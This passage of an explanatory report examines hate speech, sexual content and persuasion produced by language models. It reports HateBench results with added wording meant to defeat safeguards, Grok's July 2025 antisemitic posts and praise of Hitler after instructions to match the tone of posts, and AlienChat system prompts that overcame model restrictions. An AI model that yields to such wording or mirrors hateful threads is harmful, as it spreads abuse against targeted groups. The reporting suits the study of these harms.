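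Some of the targets would surprise people who study online abuse. Averaged over all personas, comments about sexual orientations scored 0.33 and comments about races 0.22. Bisexual and asexual people received more abuse than heterosexual people, which fits the usual pattern. But comments about Northern Europeans scored 0.29 and comments about Africans 0.10, and men received more abuse than women. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training corrected abuse of some groups more thoroughly than abuse of others. They did not test this explanation.

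The researchers generated five comments for each pair of persona and subject and reported the highest score, so every figure is higher than a typical comment would score. The scores also count comments that aren't hate speech, such as a sneer at software engineers. The personas can still be compared, because the researchers scored them all the same way. The biggest change since 2023 is in how readily models refuse.

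### Which models write hate speech on request?

Two studies of text generated about the same 34 identity groups show how much refusals have changed. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, and *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with those six and three newer ones. Each model received six short requests about each group, three negative and three neutral or positive. It responded to each request three times under each of three conditions, one with the request unaltered and two with added wording meant to defeat its safeguards. This gives 1,836 outputs per model (34 × 6 × 3 × 3) and 16,524 for the nine models in the replication.

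| Model | Hateful outputs, 2025 study | Hateful outputs, 2026 replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | not tested | 0 |

In the replication, three OpenAI models produced no hate speech, while Mistral-7B-Instruct produced it in 68% of its outputs. Only 918 of Mistral's outputs were responses to negative requests, so if the labels are right, at least 335 of its hateful texts were responses to requests that were neutral or positive in themselves, presumably because of the added wording.

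Of the 5,054 hateful outputs, 4,320 came from the conditions with wording meant to defeat safeguards. In those conditions, 39% of outputs were hateful, compared with 13% in the normal condition. Since the first study, both versions of the wording had stopped working on GPT-4, and one had stopped working on GPT-3.5. Developers can evidently fix such weaknesses in models they run themselves.

The rise among the older open models is harder to explain, because Becker and colleagues used the same versions as the first study. A likely reason is that three people labelled the 2025 outputs, while the 2026 study used GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model. Becker and colleagues checked 900 of its labels by hand and agreed with 88% of them. When it was wrong, it had usually labelled harmless text as hateful, and they judged that about a fifth of the texts it labelled as hate speech were not. For OPT, whose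 count rose most sharply, they disagreed with 36% of the labels. The counts for the open models are therefore probably too high.

The zeros are more reliable, since the judge made no mistakes in the hand-checked samples from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. But they show only that six simple requests and two pieces of wording that had been public for years failed on these models, and other prompts might work. GPT-5-nano is also a small model from August 2025, and none of the nine models is close to the strongest systems of late 2026.

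Whether a model produces hate speech also doesn't depend only on whether it is open or closed. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, produced no hate speech in the form in which OpenAI released it. But its refusals hold only if users don't modify it, and someone who wants hate speech can avoid the work of modifying it by downloading Mistral's model instead.

The two studies also differ from Deshpande and colleagues on which groups are most at risk. In the replication, religious groups had the highest share of hateful outputs, and groups defined by disability or sexuality had the lowest. In the persona study, comments about sexual orientation were the most toxic. The models, requests and measures all differ, so there is no good basis for saying that language models in general produce more hateful text about one kind of group than about others.

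Neither version of HateBench systematically varied tone, format, speaker or reader, so the results show which models comply but not what fine-grained control adds once a model does. They do suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, since the share of hateful text ranged from zero to two-thirds across models, a much larger difference than the extra classifier made in *ToxiGen*.

### The Grok episode of July 2025

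Grok is a chatbot owned by xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk, the owner of X. Users of X can tag Grok in a post and it replies in public, so a change to its system prompt can affect many conversations at once. On Friday, July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the weekend, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Another line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

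A second change followed on Monday, July 7, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code around Grok accidentally restored old instructions. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot on Tuesday afternoon.

By then Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video-game character. It had treated a Jewish surname as a sign of hatred towards white people, and when users asked what it meant, it listed antisemitic stereotypes. When a user asked which historical figure should deal with the supposed problem, it named Hitler. When another user asked why, it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

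The surname came from a troll account that had mocked children killed in a Texas flood. Grok linked that account to a woman in a screenshot, but NPR found what appears to be the same video posted online in 2021, and the account seems to have had nothing to do with her. Elsewhere on X, neo-Nazi accounts got Grok to recommend a second Holocaust, and other users had it write violent rape stories. Grok produced some of the Nazi references unprompted.

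#### Which instructions did it?

A copy of xAI's full statement, posted under the title *groks instructies*, lists eleven restored instructions. Most of them look harmless. They told Grok to reply in the language of the post, leave out links and admit when it was guessing. xAI's engineers tested the lines to find out which ones caused the behaviour, and they blamed three:

- Grok should speak plainly and not fear offending people who are politically correct.
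- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

None of the three instructions mentions Jews or any other group, and two have nothing to do with politics. The instruction about tone is the most revealing, because it lets whoever wrote the post set the tone of the reply. It can produce a cheerful reply to a cheerful post, but also a reply that suits a neo-Nazi thread. xAI said that Grok had put following the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. Musk likewise said that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

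This case therefore involved two of the three routes to harm. xAI gave careless instructions, which it says was an accident, and some users deliberately exploited them. The users needed no technical skill because they could set the tone by writing a post.

#### How far can we trust the explanation?

xAI investigated itself, and its statement gives the conclusions of its tests without the results. It doesn't say how many hateful posts Grok wrote, or how many remained after the engineers removed each line. There are also reasons to think that the restored instructions weren't the whole cause.

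Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) points out that Grok had already repeated an antisemitic claim about Jewish control of Hollywood on July 5, two days before the faulty update. The line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added on purpose, was in force at the same time as the restored instructions. NPR linked the posts to that line, and xAI removed it on the Tuesday. Because the two sets of instructions overlapped, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

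xAI also stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying model. This is true in the sense that the engineers changed the instructions and left the model alone. But an instruction can only bring out what a model is able to write. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by the posts, since developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. Another model might have followed the same three lines and become merely chatty.

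#### What xAI changed

xAI deleted the restored instructions, replayed the threads that had caused trouble to check that the replies were now acceptable, and added more monitoring and more checks before release. It also published the new system prompt. The permission for politically incorrect claims survived in the new version, with a stricter demand for empirical evidence, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Further instructions told Grok not to engage with users who seemed to be provoking or manipulating it.

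The posts continued to cause problems after they were deleted. Grok 4, a new version that xAI released on July 9, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. Willison (2025), a software developer, records that xAI then added another instruction telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on what earlier versions had said. A chatbot that can search the web can therefore pick up its own past output even after the original instruction is removed.

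The *New York Times* measured a milder effect of the same kind of control by asking successive versions of Grok a set of political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Answers on social subjects such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Short instructions can thus shift a chatbot's answers easily, but not precisely. In May, someone at xAI had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball.

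This imprecision is the main thing the Grok episode adds to the laboratory studies. Deshpande and colleagues knew they were asking the model to imitate a bad person, whereas xAI instructed Grok to be frank, match the tone of posts and be engaging, and in the worst cases it praised genocide. Fine-grained control would have prevented this harm, which came from a form of control that was easy to apply but imprecise.

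### Bots and purpose-built chatbots

People have also built language models and chatbots specifically to write hateful text. Shen and colleagues describe GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a section of the forum 4chan that is notorious for racism. Bots running the model wrote 15,000 posts in one day, about 10% of everything posted on the platform that day.

Shen and colleagues also found chatbots designed for hate in OpenAI's GPT Store, where users can publish their own versions of ChatGPT. One was called "Hate", and its creator described it as a bot that hates everything. It had buttons for writing a Facebook or Reddit post, and it produced hateful text when they pressed one. Its creator needed only a set of standing instructions, which shows that a persona could still get hateful text out of a commercial chatbot some time after the 2023 experiments.

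Shen and colleagues don't attribute either example to an organised extremist group. Extremists were more clearly involved in the Grok episode, where neo-Nazi accounts goaded the chatbot and Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right platform Gab, publicly celebrated the results. But they took advantage of a chatbot that was already misbehaving, and had no part in building it.

In 2016, before modern language models existed, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within 24 hours hostile users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler. Public chatbots seem to attract such attempts whatever technology they use. The people responsible may value the headlines more than the text itself.

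### Isn't hate speech already cheap to write?

An abusive post takes a few seconds to write and less to copy. If abusive text was never scarce, a machine that produces more of it changes little. This objection has good support. Shen and colleagues cite a count of 19,253 antisemitic tweets sent to journalists during the 2016 US presidential campaign, years before GPT-3. If the 15,000 posts GPT-4chan made on its record day were 10% of the total, other users wrote about 135,000 that day.

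The objection is strongest for the volume of hate speech. Researchers have shown that models can write hateful text in bulk. *ToxiGen* contains about 137,000 statements that were meant to be toxic, and *PersonaHate* is larger. But the size of these collections doesn't measure how much more hate speech reaches people. GPT-4chan is a rare case in which generated posts appeared on a platform, and it needed bots and accounts as well as a model.

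Variety is a better argument that finer control makes hate speech easier to produce, because fresh wording helps a campaign get past filters that recognise copies. Fine-grained control also has its clearest measured advantage in variety, which comes from the speaker profiles in *PersonaHate*. Whether the added variety keeps more posts online depends on the platform's detectors.

The evidence on veiled hatred is mixed. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that 98.2% of the *ToxiGen* statements, which GPT-3 generated, contain no slurs or other profanity. Half of the statements are harmless by design, which raises the figure, but even among the toxic half the share was between 94% and 99.8% for every group. GPT-3 seems at first to be far subtler than people, because the share was only 26% and 30% in two large collections of human posts from Twitter.

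The comparison is not fair, however, because the researchers chose veiled examples in order to get veiled statements. Other researchers have looked for veiled hatred in human posts, and one collection of 22,584 Twitter posts reached 96.8%. People can evidently write this way when they want to. The model's contribution was quantity. Veiled hatred is hard to find by searching for bad words, and no earlier collection of this kind in the paper's comparison came near the size of *ToxiGen*.

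Control of style might still help people who can't write well. The residents' letter to landlords has to sound courteous and reasonable, which an angry person may find difficult. A model could turn a rant into a polite letter within seconds. This use is plausible and perhaps the most worrying, but none of the studies measured how much a model improved ordinary writers' attempts at the task.

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested whether their statements could pass as human, using a sample of 792, all written by a model. For 90.5% of them, most raters thought that a person had written the text, and the share was slightly higher for toxic statements. Because the sample included no human-written statements, a rater who answered "human" every time without reading would have scored 100%. The result shows that the sentences looked ordinary, but not whether readers could tell them from human writing.

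Languages are the least studied of the supposed advantages. *ToxiGen* is an English collection, and HateBench chose detectors that process English. McGuffie and Newhouse gave GPT-3 two real antisemitic comments in Russian and then described further comments in English. The model wrote them in understandable Russian, with more grammatical mistakes than in its English. This suggests that a propagandist could work in a language without speaking it, which would remove an obstacle for a foreign campaign. The evidence is seven short comments from a 2020 model. Today's models write much better Russian, so the obstacle has surely shrunk. Users reported hateful posts by Grok in languages other than English, and governments in Turkey and Poland reacted to the episode.

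To find out whether finer control makes hate speech easier to produce, researchers would have to compare people writing with a controllable model, with an ordinary model and alone, and record the time, cost and quality of the results. Hartvigsen, Deshpande, Shen, Becker and their colleagues all studied what the models write, but none of them timed people doing the same task. Such an experiment would raise ethical problems, although researchers could use harmless text that is similarly demanding to write, such as complaints about a fictional group.

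Surveys of online abuse can't show how much of it is machine-generated, because the people who answer them have no way of knowing whether a person or a program wrote what they received. Shen and colleagues cite a report by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, in which 33% of adults had experienced online hate or harassment in 2023, up from 23% in 2022. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 might explain some of the rise, but so might changes at Twitter. Musk had bought the company shortly before, reinstated the accounts of avowed white supremacists and dismissed much of the staff responsible for safety, and NPR reports that antisemitic posts there surged in the following months.

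## When does sexual or obscene text do harm?

Sexual text does harm when someone aims it at a real person who doesn't want it, and when it involves or reaches minors. Swearing and erotic stories that adults choose to read rarely hurt anyone directly, although some experts fear that adults will become dependent on a chatbot that writes such stories. Filters often remove both kinds of text because they use the same words.

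### Who gets hurt?

Profanity is the mildest case. A plumber who uses a model to write a profane complaint about a supplier may offend the supplier but do little other harm. Fine-grained control adds little beyond letting the user set the tone.

Consensual erotic fiction is about invented adults, and its reader requested it, so it has no obvious victim. Control over the generated text lets the reader choose the plot, the narrator's voice and how explicit the story is. A companion chatbot adds a character who keeps the same name and personality from one conversation to the next. People may become attached to such a character in a way they seldom do to a book.

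Sexual harassment can use exactly the same words as erotic fiction. Suppose a man takes a paragraph from an erotic story, gives the heroine a colleague's name and sends it to her. A word filter would treat both versions alike, since her name isn't on its list of blocked words. With fine-grained control of generated text, he could also add details of her office, imitate the voice of someone she knows and word every message differently.

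A model can't easily tell who will receive its text, so rules about abusing individuals are hard to write. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, bars hateful content about protected groups even if the user asks for it. Its rule against abusing individuals does not apply if the user explicitly asks for abuse and no other rule forbids it. This exception suits one of its examples, a balding professor who wants to be mocked, but a harasser could request abuse about a victim by describing them in the same terms.

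Sexual text raises separate problems when minors are its subjects and when they are its readers. Companies ban sexual text about minors for every user, so checking the reader's age doesn't help. Sexual text about adults may be lawful but still unsuitable for a 14-year-old, so whether it is acceptable depends on the reader's age.

### What is obscene in law?

In the United States, courts use a test from *Miller v. California*, a Supreme Court case of 1973 about sexual brochures that a man had posted to people who hadn't asked for them. A work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

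- The average person, applying the standards of the local community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex.
- It describes sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
- Taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Swearing alone isn't obscene under this test because it describes no sexual conduct, and explicit medical texts aren't obscene if they have scientific value. Words without pictures can be obscene, as the court held the same day in *Kaplan v. California*, but a novel with any serious merit is not. The court ruled in 1969 that a state can't punish people merely for having obscene material at home, though it can still punish those who sell it.

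The test is hard to apply to chatbots. It is unclear what "the work as a whole" means for a conversation that has run for six months, and a single model serves thousands of communities with different standards.

States may keep sexual material from minors that adults are free to buy. The federal definition of child pornography covers images but not writing, so prosecutors have to rely on obscenity law to pursue sexual writing about minors.

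China's criminal law also defines obscenity by explicit sexual description and exempts medical works and literature of artistic value. It differs more in whom the state prosecutes. AlienChat was a companion app, built on language models from outside China, in which users chatted privately with invented characters. Two people who ran it went to prison, and on December 3, 2026, a Shanghai appeal court upheld their sentences of four years and 18 months, according to 刘 (2026) in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a report for the Beijing News.

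The app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. The Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) reports in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) that investigators sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and judged 3,618 (29%) obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users. The sample excludes non-paying users, who may have behaved differently.

### Who is the author of a chatbot's reply?

The lawyers in the AlienChat case argued for more than two years about whether the defendants had produced obscene material or only disseminated it. Prosecutors charged them with disseminating it, but the trial court convicted them of producing it, largely because they had written and revised system prompts that overcame the model's restrictions. The appeal court decided they had done both.

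Fine-grained control was thus the ground for criminal liability. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a separate case, mainly about images, in which a court in Yuyao used similar reasoning. The court held that the defendants controlled the output because, although users picked the characters and typed the requests, they did so within a framework the defendants had built. One of the judges added that sentencing should distinguish private, on-demand text from material spread in public, and should account for how easily AI inflates the number of items.

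The defence in the AlienChat case disputed both that the prompt caused the obscene replies and that the chats did harm. A lawyer for one defendant told the South China Morning Post (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026) that the prompt was meant to make the characters more responsive, and that foreign models of the time tended to write pornographic replies anyway. If so, the prompt may have added little. Running the same models with and without it and counting the obscene replies would test this. The lawyer also asked who was harmed by a private chat that the user had steered. Yan Erpeng, a law professor, questioned why the state should punish the "helpers" when it had not charged the users.

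An unnamed analyst answered that a product designed to supply explicit text disrupts social order even if each chat is private. This is a claim about public morals, which won't persuade someone who thinks harm requires a victim. The argument about control is stronger. Whoever writes standing instructions for thousands of conversations has more influence over the text than any one user, although this shows only who is responsible for the text, not that it is harmful.

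### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon came under restrictions in 2021 after players generated sexual scenarios involving minors. Latitude, the game's developer, agreed with the ban. But Latitude recalls in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had very little time to choose between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sexual themes and fantasy violence.

Latitude built its own filter, which worked badly. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The system automatically banned some players by mistake. Others lost their accounts over text the game had written, because both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material, which the game sometimes produced unasked. Punishing users for such text treats it as deliberate misuse,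 even though some of the harm arose from ordinary play.

Staff also began reading flagged stories, which players had thought were private. A researcher quoted in Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica* estimated that almost half of the players were involved with explicit stories, so many adults writing lawful fiction had reason to worry. In May 2021, about 100 story extracts appeared on 4chan. AI Dungeon traces them to a contractor labelling data for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual text about children.

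Latitude ended the human review that August. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* explains that requests that set off OpenAI's filter now went to Latitude's own models, which were slower. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes a later policy, under which the game writes several possible replies and shows one that passes a filter for the sexual exploitation of children. It doesn't penalise players in private games, and no human reads those games. This policy suits the problem better because it limits what the model writes without treating every false alarm as an offence.

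### What else do obscenity filters remove?

Pornography filters were blocking health advice long before chatbots existed. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), Caroline Richardson and colleagues tested seven filtering products using searches that a teenager might make.

| Filter setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
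|---|---|---|
| Least strict | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Strictest | 91% | 24% |

At their strictest setting, the filters caught four percentage points more pornography than at their mildest, but blocked about 17 times as many health sites. Even at the mildest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites found with some searches about sexuality, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". These filters are long obsolete, but the trade-off between catching pornography and blocking health information remains.

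Word lists have since shaped what language models learn. Google built C4, a large collection of web pages for training models, by discarding every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded pages into groups. Only 31% of the pages fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

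Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were among the most likely to be removed. The researchers read small samples of the discarded pages and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Many of the rest were pornographic, so the list had some use. But it also removed ordinary writing about gay people's lives from the training data. Hate-speech detectors make related mistakes with the word "gay".

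Judging a text by its purpose avoids some of these losses. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model should answer a plain question about what happens in the body during intercourse and not treat it as a request for erotica. These rules describe what OpenAI wants, though, and a model may still refuse.

### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot replies. The rules allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children, though they set some limits on sexual descriptions. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

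Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also admitted that it had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently, and declined to release the revised rules. In a *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US senator Ed Markey urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots altogether.

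Staff and contractors used the guidelines to decide what to train the chatbots to do, so the guidelines could affect the chatbots' replies even when nobody tried to trick them. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but the Reuters report showed that the company's written rules had allowed such conversations. Evelyn Douek, who studies platform rules at Stanford Law School, distinguished a platform that lets a user post troubling material from a company whose own product writes it.

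### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI has moved slowly towards allowing erotica and then away from it. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI still barred explicit erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts, but said that many users had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one. The same month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would get access to erotica. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

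OpenAI planned to allow erotica in ChatGPT as text only, without explicit images, audio or video. It first scheduled the launch for December 2025, delayed it twice and shelved the plan in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Investors saw little profit in it relative to the risk to the company's reputation. In early September the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

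OpenAI also faced a technical obstacle. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about illegal acts, which proved hard to filter out. Permitting one kind of sexual text while excluding another is a problem of fine-grained control that OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded laboratories, had not solved by that spring.

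### Should chatbots write erotica for adults?

The case for allowing sexual text starts with the claim that it has no victim. Adults may buy explicit novels, and a story a machine writes for one willing reader seems no worse. Demand is large, as the use of AI Dungeon showed. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post that favours exploring the idea of allowing such text, observes that people were already having sexual conversations with ChatGPT and ignoring its warnings. If the big companies refuse to allow it, some of these users will go to smaller ones that attract less scrutiny.

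The main argument against allowing erotica is that a chatbot, unlike a novel, interacts with its users, who may become attached to it. OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing, a group of eight experts, unanimously warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One member pointed to people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to the chatbot. China has regulated this kind of risk directly since July 2026, with special rules for AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction, as 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*.

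The council's warning deserves weight, but it is a prediction, and OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexual chats and attachment before deciding. The risk also seems to come more from a persistent, affectionate character than from explicit words. If so, a ban on erotica would still allow affectionate companions that avoid sexual content, and it would prevent a novelist from getting help with a single explicit scene.

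Much of the practical dispute is about age. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but at one point its system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget reports that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week. At the same error rate, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI replied that its system matched industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Not all of those teenagers would ask for erotica, and many could find it elsewhere, but the council expected that some would certainly gain access to it through ChatGPT.

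With a stricter threshold, more adults are mistaken for minors. OpenAI said it would give anyone of uncertain age the under-18 version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*. Misjudged adults then have to prove their age or use that version. Identity documents are more reliable than guesses, but they can link a real name to someone's sexual reading, and the AI Dungeon leak shows why people might hesitate to share them.

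Correctly identifying a user as a teenager does not guarantee that a chatbot is safe for them. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with tighter limits on explicit content for users it takes to be 13 to 17 (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Seven weeks later, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk after testing it (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

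## Does tailoring messages to a group make them more persuasive?

Tailoring a message to its reader seems to make it slightly more persuasive on average, though in some trials it made no measurable difference. In the largest trial, the estimated gain was less than half a percentage point. Generated text can be quite persuasive without any tailoring, so its persuasiveness alone doesn't show that tailoring works. There is even less evidence about minority groups, and the clearest case of a campaign aimed at one predates modern language models.

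### Persuasion with and without tailoring

Suppose a council wants residents to support a new bus lane. A model writes one general message, plus a version for each resident tailored to their age, job and politics. Support is 50% among people who get no message, 56% among those who read the general one and 57% among those who read their own version. The general message raised support by six points, and tailoring added only one more. A headline saying that personalised AI messages raised support by seven points would be accurate but would mislead people about the effect of tailoring.

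To measure the two effects separately, researchers have the same model write every message and decide at random who gets which:

- no message
- a generic message
- a message tailored to the reader
- a mismatched message, tailored to a different kind of person

Random assignment makes the four groups alike on average, so later differences between them come from the messages or from chance. Comparing the generic message with no message shows how persuasive the generic message is, and comparing the tailored message with the generic one shows what tailoring adds.

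An instruction to tailor a message might also make the text livelier or longer. Trials can control for this with a mismatched message, tailored to a group the reader doesn't belong to, because it would share those changes. But a trial that compares only matched and mismatched messages can't show whether a good match persuades readers or a bad match puts them off.

There is strong evidence that generated text persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people and with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as on opinions. Far fewer researchers have measured the effect of tailoring. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive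 Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

### Holidays, sneakers and foreign policy

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. Most tested whether people preferred adverts or speeches written to match their own personality or moral values. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were statistically significant in the expected direction.

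Their last study is the most useful here because it included generic adverts. ChatGPT wrote adverts for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to each of 297 people's most extreme personality trait. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the tailored Rome advert first rated it 0.43 points higher than others rated the generic one. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Its 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.08 to 0.53. People who saw the tailored advert first also said they would pay $117 more for the trip, though the interval for that difference almost reached zero. For the sneakers, neither difference was statistically significant.

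However, participants only reported how persuasive the adverts were and what they would be willing to pay, and nobody actually bought a holiday. The researchers had also left out agreeableness, a trait for which tailoring hadn't worked in their earlier studies. Leaving it out makes the result a poor guide to tailoring in general, although it is a sensible way to design an advert.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used all four conditions. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. For tailored messages, it received one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, ethnicity, religion, job or party. The table gives the increase in support, in percentage points, compared with people who read no message.

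| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones. The P value was 0.226, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 23% of the time if tailoring made no difference. That P value implies a rough 95% interval from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. The trial therefore rules out a large average benefit from this kind of tailoring, but not a small one.

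GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive when it had nine facts about the reader than when it had one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Matz and her co-author Jacob Teeny warned against treating the GPT-4 result as proof that AI can't improve personalised persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed. They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation.

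### Debates and conversations

A conversation might make better use of personal data than a single message. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans take part in 600 short debates against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

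The researchers measured the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent afterwards. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Odds compared with a human without data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | 81.2% higher | 26.0% to 160.7% higher |
| GPT-4 without data | 21.9% higher | 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher |
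| Human with data | 15.7% lower | 42.2% lower to 23.0% higher |

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't measure the effect of tailoring. Personal data raised GPT-4's own odds by about 49% (1.812 divided by 1.219). That is a large effect, but only 150 people debated GPT-4 in each condition and the P value was 0.04, so the true effect could be much smaller. The personal data didn't visibly change GPT-4's writing style. Salvi and colleagues suspect it changed which arguments the model chose, but haven't confirmed this.

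*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, measured the effect of tailoring far more precisely. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. To tailor the messages, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They adapted others using data that also included age, gender and politics, or had a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

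Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than other changes did. No personalisation method added more than one point.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
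| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

The instruction to use facts and evidence also reduced the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. Someone who wants to mislead voters may therefore gain more from a model that makes many claims than from personal data about each voter.

### Real donations

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested tailoring with real money in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*. They gave each participant a ten-cent bonus to keep or share among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short post, written by a person or by GPT-4.5, that was generic, tailored or mismatched. For the tailored posts, the researchers sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. A mismatched post was written for someone who differed on all four traits, so an older, religious,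 right-wing man might read an appeal written for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The difference between tailored and generic posts was 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21).

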